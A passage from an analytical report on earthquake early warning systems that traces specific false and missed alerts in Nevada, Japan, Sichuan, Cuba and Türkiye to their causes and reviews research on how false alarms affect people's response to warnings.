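Even an impartial reviewer would have to rely on the agency's instruments to count misses. Each of the three misses in fiscal 2023 is known because one station stood where the shaking was strongest. If the same earthquake had struck between stations, the agency would not have recorded a miss. After two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, Mousavi described videos of people reacting to their phones as some of the most robust evidence that Google's system had worked. The videos show that alerts reached some people 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking, but they don't measure misses, because people who got no alert had no reason to start filming.

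Publishing a list of individual events partly addresses the problem of self-assessment. Japan's lists give the forecast shaking, recorded shaking and delay for every warning, and include every earthquake at the warning level that the software missed. Anyone who finds the agency's criterion too lenient can apply a stricter one, and one such criterion raises the 20 percent figure to 45 percent.

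## Reports on individual failures

A list of warnings shows which ones were wrong but seldom why. For a few failures, the operator or the press has published enough detail to trace the error from the instruments to the alerts sent to phones.

### Nevada, December 2025

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The USGS says three seismometers near the California border gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres. A fourth was broken, and a fifth, in an urban area, responded to local noise. Urban stations often do this, but rarely strongly enough to matter.

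The software mistook these readings for a single earthquake. ShakeAlert needs data from at least four stations. The communications fault caused bad readings from three, so a bad reading from one more was enough to meet that minimum.

ShakeAlert also has filters that should reject such signals. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that Angie Lux, who works on the system at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said it should have discarded the bad data. The director of Nevada's seismological laboratory said a faulty power system at one station had contributed to the false alert, and Lux said that station had caused data transmission problems.

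Phones sounded alerts in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles (290 kilometres) from the supposed epicentre, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. ShakeAlert's 100-kilometre limit on alerts applies only for the first five seconds, so the false estimate probably lasted longer.

Staff removed the event from the USGS website and temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. In January 2026 the USGS was still changing how the software recognises false triggers while trying to keep detection fast.

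The Nevada alert was apparently the first time that ShakeAlert warned the public of a non-existent earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more, but at least the second time that its software had reported one. Lux told reporters that it was the system's first false alert. The 2024 performance review that she led lists seven false detections of that size, one of which had no earthquake behind it. Both counts can be right because many detections never lead to a public alert.

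Graff also mentions that in 2023 the MyShake app woke users at 3:19 a.m. with a test alert, sent seven hours early because of a time zone mix-up. ShakeAlert had not detected anything, and this earlier false alarm doesn't belong in either count.

### Japan, October 2026

At about 12:38 p.m. on October 16, 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Kamchatka, about 160 kilometres underground. Two minutes later, Japan's system warned the public of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. An earthquake three magnitude units larger releases about 30,000 times as much energy, and no instrument has ever recorded a magnitude 9.9 earthquake.

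The Japan Meteorological Agency's first statement, *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), gave the wrong location and magnitude but no cause. The agency issued two more statements that day. *緊急地震速報の過大予測、2020年の再発防止機能が働かず 気象庁が謝罪* (Akinai, 2026) goes through all three statements, which show how the error grew.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's earthquake early warning software put the epicentre too far away. The agency's map, reproduced in TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026), shows the real epicentre just south of Kamchatka and the software's well to the east, in the Pacific.

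The software then used that location to calculate a magnitude of 9.9, with a formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan. Because seismic waves weaken with distance, such a formula scales up readings from distant earthquakes, and it overestimates the magnitude if the assumed distance is too great.

Finally, the software forecast the shaking from a different epicentre, much closer to Japan. ta3's *Japonsko vystrašilo varovanie pred extrémnym zemetrasením* (2026), which relays a Kyodo report on the agency's findings in November, suggests that the first estimate of the epicentre lay outside the area the software covers, so the software moved it inside. The forecast therefore combined a magnitude calculated for a very distant earthquake with a much nearer location, and it reached intensity 7.

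A safeguard introduced after an earlier false alarm should have prevented this. On July 30, 2020, the system estimated a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the remote island of Torishima at 7.3 and placed it off the Boso Peninsula, near Tokyo. It warned much of eastern and central Japan, where nobody recorded any shaking. The agency found that the software had used a station more than 800 kilometres away, and decided to exclude stations more than 700 kilometres from the epicentre when calculating magnitude. According to ta3, the agency introduced this rule in 2020 but accidentally left it out of a system update in 2022, and the software then ran without it for about four years.

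The agency restored the rule at about 9:30 p.m. on the day of the false warning. It then ran the Kamchatka earthquake through the software again and got no warning, although it had not yet fixed the mismatch between the two epicentres, so the missing rule was enough to explain the false warning. It is unclear whether matching epicentres would also have prevented it, because a magnitude 9.9 earthquake might produce a warning even from farther away. News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency had corrected both defects by November 17.

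The warning set off alarms on millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). Automatic protection also cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. Metropolis' *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reports that service resumed at 12:55, seven minutes after the agency cancelled the warning. Some phones played the same chime for the cancellation as for the warning.

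The estimate remained wrong as more data arrived. In *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報 千島列島 気象庁から取消通知（筆者は初めて見た）誤報か？*, a blog post written that afternoon, Akiyama (2026) describes a public monitoring site that still showed magnitude 9.9 at the 36th update, while stations across the country recorded almost no shaking. Comparing the forecast with the shaking already measured could have exposed the error long before the eight minutes were up.

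The false warning also exposed a fault in delivery. ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026) carries reports that the warning did not reach phones on the network of Docomo, a major mobile carrier, because unusual data was misread. The same fault during a real earthquake would have left Docomo's customers without a warning.

### Japan's earlier failures

Several earlier failures in Japan also began with an update, a faulty station or a badly chosen setting. Some produced only a "forecast", which is more sensitive than the public warning and which the agency provides mainly for companies and machines.

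On August 25, 2009, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a false public earthquake warning after a station in Chiba sent amplitudes that were far too large. The agency found that a contractor had updated the station's software the day before. The contractor was hired to change only the part that measures seismic intensity, but also changed the early-warning part and introduced an error. That September, the agency promised to test the whole system after every update, instead of only the parts that had changed, and to run updated software on trial before using it.

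That promise should have covered the 2022 update. If staff had replayed the 2020 Torishima earthquake after it, they would probably have found that the 700-kilometre rule was missing.

A defect can also stay hidden because warnings are rare. On October 16, 2016, the agency correctly warned five prefectures of an earthquake off Miyagi, but the message omitted the earthquake's location. *10月16日16時37分頃の宮城県沖を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報について* (2016) attributes the omission to a software update made twenty days earlier, on September 26.

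On August 1, 2016, a power fault at a single station in Futtsu produced a false forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake with shaking of intensity 7. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues forecasts based on data from one station because factories need them quickly to stop machines. But by then over 40 percent of people in the Tokyo area were also getting forecasts in some way, according to a paper for one of the agency's panels. Phone apps passed on the false forecast, and it affected some trains. According to the same paper, no cancellation went out, but Metropolis reports that one did after 15 seconds.

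The agency stopped using 15 stations with the same kind of power supply. *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016) estimates that this could delay the detection of a shallow earthquake near one of them by up to about four seconds. S-waves travel about 16 kilometres in that time, so some people could have lost their whole warning because of this precaution against false alarms.

The agency also planned to reject impossibly large amplitudes and to cap the magnitude at a seismologically plausible value. The published accounts of the 2026 failure don't explain how an estimate of 9.9 got past that cap. Even a cap of 9.5, the magnitude of the largest earthquake on record, would probably not have prevented the warning, because an earthquake that large in the Kurils would also be very dangerous.

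On 20 October 2016, the software combined noise at a station in Tochigi with a real magnitude 5.3 earthquake in Chiba. *10月20日11時49分頃の千葉県北東部を震源とする地震に関する緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016) reports that one update placed a magnitude 7.2 earthquake far to the southwest, at a depth of 360 kilometres. The agency published no intensity forecast because it doesn't issue them for earthquakes that deep. Some private providers calculated their own intensities from the same false data and sent them to users, bypassing the agency's depth limit.

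In January 2018 the software similarly combined two real but small earthquakes on opposite coasts of Honshu and warned the Tokyo region of a large one. The overestimate of June 2024 occurred because a misplaced epicentre led the software to treat S-waves as P-waves.

On August 18, 2025, a software safeguard caused forecasts to briefly overestimate a magnitude 4.6 earthquake off the coast of central Japan as a 6.4. According to *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025), each seabed station there has one instrument for velocity and another for acceleration. If either went outside its set range, the software treated the data as suspect and held both readings at their last value for a few seconds.

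The software estimates magnitude from how far the ground has moved, which it calculates by integrating acceleration twice. Before filtering, a constant reading of only 0.01 metres per second squared for three seconds would look like a movement of 4.5 centimetres (½*at*², where *a* is acceleration and *t* is time). The real acceleration would have kept changing direction, and most of the movement would have cancelled out. The agency corrected the range and stopped using the two affected stations for a week. The public got no warning because the forecast intensity reached only 4.

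### Sichuan, August 2026

The false magnitude 7.7 alert in Sichuan lasted only briefly. The table combines the laboratory's log, as Global Times reports it, with the distance S-waves travel at 4 kilometres a second. The distances don't account for the earthquake's depth.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Distance covered by S-waves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 20 km |
| 6 | 6.4 | 24 km |
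| 7 | 3.7 | 28 km |
| 8 | 4.1 | 32 km |
| 16 | 3.9 | 64 km |

A rule requiring two consecutive estimates above magnitude 6 would still have sent an alert, at six seconds. Requiring three would have prevented the alert, because the estimate at seven seconds was not above 6.

In a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, this two-second wait would increase the radius of the area that gets no warning from 20 to 28 kilometres, nearly doubling the area. If delivering the alert took another five seconds, the wait would increase the radius from 40 to 48 kilometres and the area by 44 percent, and people 100 kilometres away would have 13 seconds of warning instead of 15.

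The operator could therefore alert nearby places at once and wait for a second or third estimate before alerting distant ones. ShakeAlert similarly limits alerts to within 100 kilometres for the first five seconds. In Sichuan, fewer people would have received the false alert under this approach, but those near the epicentre would still have received it.

Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) reports that China's official network put the earthquake at magnitude 4.7, so the estimate of 3.9 at 16 seconds was still 0.8 too low. With a public alert threshold of 4.5, a system that waited for the estimate to settle would have missed the earthquake.

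The operator cannot choose a waiting time from one log without knowing how often a high first estimate falls sharply like this and how often it proves right. The laboratory said that some error was inevitable so early in an earthquake and promised to investigate the cause, which neither report gives.

### Cuba, August 2026

On August 18, 2026, phones from Havana to Santiago de Cuba displayed an earthquake alert. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Why Did a Seismic Alert Ring in Cuba Without an Earthquake Occurring?* that Cuba's national seismological centre said its stations had recorded no earthquake. Google's Android system, which operates in Cuba, is the suspected source, but Ortiz found no official confirmation of what triggered the alert.

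### Two large underestimates

The most serious known error by Google's earthquake alert system was an underestimate. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, the system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. According to Google figures that the BBC reported in 2025, the system sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people got the milder "Be Aware" notice, which would have woken few of them.

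The system also underestimated the second large earthquake that day. It sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts and just under 4 million "Be Aware" notices.

Google attributed the errors to limitations in its detection algorithms. It later changed the algorithms and reran them on the first earthquake, producing 10 million "Take Action" alerts and 67 million "Be Aware" notices. This was a very large improvement, but the engineers already knew the software had failed on that earthquake. In the Türkiye earthquake of April 2025, the system still missed nearly everyone who should have received the stronger "Take Action" alert.

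ShakeAlert underestimated the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in July 2019, three months before public alerts began across California. Los Angeles already had a trial app, but the forecast shaking for the city was below the app's threshold, so users got no alert. The city later lowered the threshold, which makes alerts more likely in a similar case but doesn't improve the magnitude estimate. In 2024 the USGS addressed the estimate by adding a satellite-positioning algorithm designed for earthquakes above about magnitude 7.

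### Sensors, rules and learned models

The table covers the seven overestimates and false detections above for which the operator has published a specific cause. A failure can have more than one cause.

| Incident | Faulty data | Unsuitable rule or program | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, August 2009 | yes | | yes |
| Japan, August 1, 2016 | yes | yes | |
| Japan, October 20, 2016 | yes | yes | |
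| Japan, July 2020 | | yes | |
| Japan, August 2025 | | yes | |
| Nevada, December 2025 | yes | yes | |
| Japan, October 2026 | | yes | yes |

Faulty data contributed to four of the seven failures. Better sensors alone would not have prevented the other three, in which the instruments recorded real earthquakes but the software mishandled the readings. Even in Nevada, the bad readings triggered an alert only because the filters let them through.

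None of the seven accounts attributes a failure to machine learning. However, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* lists the Nevada alert as an AI incident, names ShakeAlert as the AI system and gives AI as the main cause. This classification, which software assigned automatically, fits a broad definition of AI that includes any automated decision. But the USGS describes faulty stations and inadequate safeguards, and ShakeAlert uses fixed thresholds to issue alerts.

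The causes in Cuba and Sichuan are unknown, so machine learning could have contributed. For Türkiye, the phrase "limitations in the detection algorithms" is too vague to rule out machine learning, though Google's final decision to alert also depends on fixed thresholds.

These cases don't show that learned detectors are safer. Few learned detectors alert the public without a person's approval, so they have had few opportunities to fail in this way. A learned detector would also depend on the same stations and data links. It might have recognised the noise in Nevada if its training data had included similar faults, but it would have been less likely to recognise the artificial signal of August 2025, which the software created by freezing a reading.

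After a failure, operators usually add a rule against the error, then replay the event to confirm that the rule works. The agency did this after the Kamchatka earthquake, as Google did after the first Türkiye earthquake. In 2016 the agency also tested a new method of locating earthquakes on the October failure, and the new method excluded the noise that had caused the old method's error. Such a replay is necessary, but operators learn little from it about the next failure, which may have a different cause. A better test would replay every past failure after every update, together with invented ones such as frozen readings, dead links and earthquakes far outside the network.

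### Failures without a report

Published cases over-represent dramatic false alarms. Japan's agency counted 61 false warnings and 101 missed earthquakes up to December 2025. The well-known false warnings of 2009, 2018 and 2020 are three of the 61. Most of the missed earthquakes were small or remote, and reporters have little to write about when an alert never comes, unless many people die. The proportions in the table above therefore don't show how common each cause is. Six of the table's seven rows also come from Japan, partly because the agency tends to publish explanations, even for forecasts that most people never saw.

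Early accounts can also be wrong or incomplete. On the day of the Nevada alert, Lux suggested that the cause was noise from sources such as construction work, trains or wind. A week later the investigation pointed to a power fault, and in January the USGS described a communications fault at three stations. When the Japanese agency issued its second statement, at 5:30 p.m. on October 16, it had not yet reported that a safeguard against this error already existed and had stopped working.

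Many errors never lead to a report because someone corrects them quickly. After the Nevada alert, Yaareb Altaweel of the USGS told reporters that he had seen the system exaggerate an earthquake's magnitude or depth before, and that the seismologist on duty had corrected the error immediately.

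## How people respond to false alarms and misses

After phones across Cuba displayed a false earthquake alert in August 2026, Enrique Arango, head of the National Seismological Service, warned that "when the alarm is real, no one will believe it." *Enrique Arango Warns After False Earthquake Alert* (Marquez, 2026) also reports that Google denied sending the alert and that an unnamed source at the state telecommunications company blamed an internal test. If the source is right, the alert did not come from a detection error, but people may still trust later warnings less.

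Arango worries that false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves at the next alert (the "cry wolf" claim). People may also ignore alerts for other reasons, so low response alone doesn't prove the claim. A good test would compare people who have had many false alarms with otherwise similar people who have had few, and record what both groups do at the next alert, but most studies do only part of this.

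### Casualties where false alarms are common

Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings issued by forecasters in the United States, about three quarters of which are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

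The result is based on actual casualties, so it doesn't depend on what people remember doing or say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter had no record of who took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons. The southeastern United States, for example, has many mobile homes and many short-lived tornadoes, which are probably hard to warn about. The analysis allowed for differences such as tornado strength and the length of the warning, but if it missed an important one, false alarms could seem to cause deaths that had another cause.

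Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties and Economic Losses?*, applied a similar method to the 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, a higher false-alarm ratio was associated with more deaths and injuries and greater property losses.

This is much weaker evidence than the tornado study. Kotani and colleagues had error rates only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities share at most four false-alarm ratios, and any other difference between the four prefectures could produce the same pattern. The rates also come from the 2018 floods themselves, so the team had to assume that earlier warnings had performed the same way.

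### What residents believe and what they do

Surveys can measure whether people act on warnings, which casualty figures don't show. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The team estimated that the odds of acting fell by about 18 percent for every 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

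Those same people had little idea what the false alarm ratio was. When asked to rate how common false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50 percent in most areas. Once the team allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict the answers. One reason may be that the National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false.

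People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the same interviews, 41 percent described it as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, 35 percent as a warning given without good reason, and 7 percent as a test or malfunction, such as a siren going off by accident.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found an even wider gap between perceived and official false alarm rates in the southeastern states. They used four online surveys with more than 4,000 respondents. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of local tornado warnings were false, but the average for their counties was about 87 percent. The guesses had essentially no correlation with the county figures. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues found no link between the official false alarm rate and whether people said they had acted.

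The difference between the interviews and the online surveys looks too large to be due to chance. Based on the published coefficients, the interviews are consistent with the odds falling by roughly 7 to 28 percent for every 10 points. The online surveys are consistent with a fall of at most about 3 percent in one pair and 6 percent in the other.

Both sets of figures are less certain than they look. In the telephone survey, only 11 percent of the sampled numbers produced an interview, and each event contributed only one county's false alarm ratio, so the sample for this question is closer to 17 counties than to 804 people. In the online surveys, counties averaged only about 12.6 tornado warnings over five years. If every warning had an 87 percent chance of being false, about one county in six would have only false alarms by chance. This noise in the official ratio would hide part of any real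 effect. People may also have been recalling a tornado from long before.

When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted, 1,341 said they did not think the storm was a threat. Another 868 said previous experience indicated they were not in danger, and 459 doubted the alert. The previous experience could have been of false alarms, but it could equally have been of tornadoes that passed at a safe distance.

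Of the respondents, 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38 percent said it would make them second-guess later warnings. They were predicting their behaviour in a hypothetical situation, and many may have agreed with whatever sounded responsible.

### False flood warnings in Kyushu

Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a flood-prone region of southern Japan. People who thought that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. But as in the American surveys, the false alarm ratio that people perceived had no significant relationship with the official ratio for their municipality.

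Lim and colleagues had found the opposite for tornadoes, where people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted. The telephone interviews showed no significant effect either way. All three teams asked about beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so either could have influenced the other. People who stayed at home might justify the decision by calling the warnings unreliable, while people who often take shelter have more occasions to notice that no tornado came.

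In both Kyushu and the American Southeast, false alarms tended to make people feel better than the warnings had. Lim and colleagues found a large rise in relief and no significant change in anger. In Kyushu, the link between perceived false alarms and staying put was weaker among people who reacted with positive feelings. In their slides, Watanabe and colleagues suggest building on this by replacing *karaburi*, the Japanese word for a swing and a miss in baseball, with *suburi*, a practice swing. Their survey doesn't test whether the new word would get more people to evacuate.

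*VigiFlood* (2020) reports a more direct sign of harm from a French survey, in which 17.65 percent of respondents said they were less vigilant after what they saw as a false flood alert. Another 14.71 percent said they were never vigilant anyway. These percentages match 6 and 5 people out of 34, so the sample may have been tiny. A plausible cause identified in the paper is that French flood alerts cover a whole department, an area about the size of a county, so a correct alert can seem false to the many residents whose own town stays dry.

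### Experiments with money at stake

An experimenter can control how many false alarms people get, which removes most of the doubt about what causes their responses. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They had a temperature forecast, and some also had advice from a decision aid. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the participants were 354 psychology students who could win prize money, salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, they should therefore have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

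One version of the aid recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those were false alarms (64 percent). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68 percent). Students who got the more cautious advice trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate and say they knew of no earlier controlled experiment on weather decisions that had found it.

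Some of the distrust was reasonable. If both groups faced the same weather, the 11 extra recommendations covered only two more freezing nights, so following all of them would have cost $11,000 and saved $10,000. But the students were wrong to discount the rest of the advice as well.

Reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance, and both very low and very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms. Similarly, participants in another experiment, described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, were more willing to take a costly precaution when they saw probabilities than when they got a flat recommendation, and combining the two kept most of the benefits of each.

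People can respond too little to warnings for reasons other than false alarms, even when they are told the probability of the hazard. *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk* (Qin, 2024) reviews simulated weather tasks in which participants see the probability and can only lose points. In one, they lost 90 points for protecting against a tornado and 1,000 if one hit them unprotected, so protection was worthwhile above a probability of 9 percent. Participants in such tasks take too many risks, even though they tend to overestimate the danger slightly. Qin's own experiments suggest that they wait for too high a probability, somewhere between the one at which protection becomes worthwhile and 50 percent.

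These experiments show that false alarms can reduce compliance, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in a real emergency, because the students deciding whether to salt roads faced no danger, saw dozens of warnings in one sitting and learned the result of each.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies use several different measures of false alarms and of people's response to them.

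| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | official ratio | tornado deaths and injuries | more casualties |
| Kotani and colleagues | official ratio, by prefecture | flood casualties and losses | more deaths, injuries and property losses |
| Trainor and colleagues | official ratio | action in the past month or so | less action |
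| Lim and colleagues | official ratio | recalled action | no clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | residents' estimate | recalled action | slightly more action |
| Watanabe and colleagues | residents' estimate | evacuation | less evacuation |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | number set by experimenters | following advice | less compliance at the higher level |

Three of the four comparisons that use official ratios support the cry-wolf claim, as does the experiment. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the effect "still debatable," which is a fair description of its size, but the evidence makes it more likely than not that false alarms reduce people's response somewhat.

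It is unclear how the official ratio could affect people who don't know it. They may react to individual false alarms without counting them, or something else about their counties may explain the difference. A 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, which Kotani and colleagues describe, fits a simpler explanation. In tornado-prone parts of the United States, people in areas with more false alarms did perceive more of them. People who perceived more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less willing to act on future warnings. However, the survey measured intentions, while Trainor and colleagues asked what people had done.

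The size of the effect also depends on what counts as a response. On Sättele's curve for the Illgraben, compliance falls from 95 percent to about 12 percent at a false-alarm ratio of 90 percent. Applying the trend from the telephone interviews to the same 95 percent starting point, about 76 percent would still do something at that ratio, and about 19 percent would take shelter rather than do nothing. Both estimates are rough because they extend a trend across the whole range of ratios, but together they suggest that, as false alarms become more common, people may stop taking shelter long before they stop checking the news.

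### What people do after an earthquake alert

People often take little physical action even when an earthquake alert is correct. *Residents' Reactions to Earthquake Early Warnings in Japan* reports on a survey of 299 residents about a warning that Japan's system issued in Gunma and neighbouring regions on June 17, 2018. Most stayed still to prepare themselves mentally for the shaking, not because they thought it was safer. They nevertheless considered the warning effective because it gave them time for this mental preparation.

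According to Doshisha University, later research involving Nakayachi similarly concluded that mobile phone alerts do not prompt people to protect themselves. *Effects of Disaster Literacy Factors on People's Reaction to the Earthquake Early Warning* (Ohtomo, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) also treats the failure to act as an important concern in Japan.

New Zealand has no national public earthquake early warning system, but Google's automated alerts reach Android phones there. *Knowledge, perceptions, and behavioral responses to earthquake early warning* (Vinnell, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 3,150 people after two widely received alerts. Most recipients found the alert useful, but few used the time it gave them to protect themselves.

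People had expected to respond better than they did. According to EQC's *New Zealanders keen for an earthquake early warning system*, 81 percent of more than 3,000 respondents in an earlier survey said they would drop, cover and hold. Becker, Potter and colleagues (2020) report in *Earthquake early warning in Aotearoa New Zealand* that people expected to choose quick, easy actions if they had less than 10 seconds, and to move somewhere safer or help others if they had longer. The gap between the two surveys is a good reason to distrust people's predictions of what they would do after a false alarm.

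When few people respond to correct alerts, false alarms can also do less harm. If only one person in ten takes cover, even a strong cry-wolf effect can stop only that one from doing so. Instructions that get more people to act on a first alert could therefore save more lives than modestly reducing false alarms, at least until more people know what to do.

Recipients seem fairly tolerant of alerts they didn't need, but the evidence is indirect. The high ratings in Google's feedback survey came mostly from people who had felt shaking. Lauren Vinnell, who led the New Zealand survey, thinks it highly likely that few people there know about false and missed alerts, according to Massey University's *Research shows New Zealanders know very little about early earthquake warning systems*. People who don't expect errors may become less tolerant after several of them.

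In California, the USGS encourages people to treat unneeded alerts as practice. After the Mendocino earthquake of June 2026, Robert de Groot told ABC7 San Francisco that an alert without any shaking was good practice for a major earthquake. This works only if people drop, cover and hold on when they get the alert, because those who look at the phone, feel nothing and carry on are practicing the wrong response.

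### Do the tornado findings apply to automated alerts?

The tornado findings apply only partly to automated earthquake alerts. Someone who hears a tornado warning usually has several minutes to look outside, turn on the television or call a neighbour. In the southeastern surveys, 55 percent of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Looking for information takes up some of the lead time before a tornado, but it can take up all of it when an earthquake alert gives only seconds of warning, so the same amount of doubt could do more harm.

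Earthquake alerts also give clearer feedback than tornado warnings. People know within a minute or two of an earthquake alert whether the ground shook, whereas a family may never find out whether there was a tornado if it missed their house by several kilometres. People's beliefs about false earthquake alerts may therefore follow their own experience more closely than tornado surveys suggest.

Automated phone alerts also lack a familiar forecaster who can explain on television why a storm looked dangerous. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers more perceived fewer false alarms. An alert for an earthquake that never happened fits the description of a warning with no good reason behind it. Both factors might make people less forgiving of software than of forecasters, but these surveys didn't compare the two.

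The findings probably apply best to automated flood alerts, because people get hours or days of warning and can check the river themselves. If so, the speed and visibility of the hazard matter more than whether a person or a program sent the alert.

### Misses and trust

Misses can also damage trust. In the survey by Ripberger and colleagues, people who perceived more missed tornadoes trusted the National Weather Service less, as did those who perceived more false alarms. Kotani and colleagues found no clear link between missed floods and later damage, but their miss rates, like their false-alarm ratios, have the weakness of taking at most four different values.

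A miss may make people more responsive to later warnings. Kotani and colleagues describe a 2001 Japanese survey of residents affected by landslides in Hiroshima. Residents thought a later evacuation advisory was less likely to mean real damage after a hypothetical false alarm, and more likely after a correct advisory or a miss. A missed disaster reminds people that the hazard is real, although it also gives them a reason to doubt the system.

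Frequent alerts can also lead people to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. In a 2016 experiment by Oikawa and Katada, also described by Kotani and colleagues, a policy of issuing many evacuation advisories raised evacuation rates at first. The benefit faded over time, and participants took the lack of an advisory as a reason to stay. A system that rarely misses could therefore make its few misses more dangerous, because people who used to watch the river would wait for an alert instead.

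The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the average lead time of US tornado warnings fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015, as the National Weather Service concentrated on reducing false alarms. The share of tornadoes that got a warning also fell. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that giving up lead time for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, has little net effect on casualties, because both matter about equally. Better forecasts can reduce both false alarms and misses. In Japan, the false-alarm ratio of flood warnings fell from 83 to 59 percent between 2012 and 2017, while the share of floods with a warning rose from 80 to 95 percent.

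### The cost of acting for nothing

Responding to a false earthquake alert takes most people little time, but the total can be considerable. If each of a million people in northern California lost one minute to the Mendocino alert, they lost almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. That loss is still worth accepting if the same low threshold prevents a few serious injuries in a damaging earthquake. People can also get hurt while responding, for example by running for a door, although judging by the surveys from Japan and New Zealand, most hardly move.

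Residents told to evacuate worry about travel expenses, danger on the roads, inconvenience and looting, according to PR Newswire. If the evacuation turns out to be unnecessary, they can't get back the money they spent or the working day they lost.

In the haor wetlands of Bangladesh, a false flood alarm could lead a family to harvest too early. Suppose that cutting unripe rice loses a fifth of the crop, while a flood would destroy all of it. Under the cost-loss rule, the family should harvest if the chance of a flood is above 20 percent, so even a system with a false-alarm ratio of 65 percent would be worth following. But a family can harvest the crop only once. If it acts on a false alarm at the start of the season, it can't recover the lost fifth by responding to later alarms. A few such losses could discourage people from following alerts more than many false earthquake alerts would.

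### Switching alerts off

Someone who ignores an alert can still respond to the next one, but someone who has deleted the app or switched off the alerts won't get it. Opting out can also stop warnings about other hazards, because phones often receive several kinds of warning through the same channel.

Even a low opt-out rate adds up. Suppose that after each unneeded alert, 1 percent of the remaining users switch alerts off and never return. After five years, 10 percent of users would be gone if there were two unneeded alerts a year, and 39 percent if there were ten. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why an operator should track how many phones can still receive alerts, as well as how people rate the alerts they get.

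Satisfaction surveys can hide the loss of users who turn alerts off after a false alarm. Google's survey, for example, leaves them out. If the most annoyed users turn alerts off first, average satisfaction could rise while the number of people protected falls. Letting users choose a higher shaking threshold would give them an alternative to turning alerts off.

### Signals to machines

A train's automatic brake responds to the hundredth false alarm exactly as it did to the first, so each one causes the full disruption. The false magnitude 9.9 warning of October 2026 interrupted part of the Tokaido Shinkansen for about 15 minutes. A person who gets a false alert can notice there is no shaking and go back to work, but staff have to restart a stopped railway or production line.

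The cry-wolf problem can still arise among the people who decide whether to keep the machine connected. Suppose that each emergency stop costs a factory $20,000, and that stopping before a strong earthquake saves $1 million. The connection pays for itself if there are fewer than 49 false stops for each useful one. But the manager may see several $20,000 losses over many years before any benefit. If the manager disconnects the system, the factory loses all its protection at once, whereas public response to alerts can decline gradually.

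Machines also respond to very short warnings more reliably than people do. A lift can stop at the nearest floor within seconds, while many people are still looking at their phones. Under the cost-loss rule, each machine can have its own threshold, separate from the public's.

Signals meant for machines can also reach the public, as Japan's single-station forecasts did in August 2016. People then get false alarms at a rate chosen for industrial equipment.

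## Studies and cases of human review

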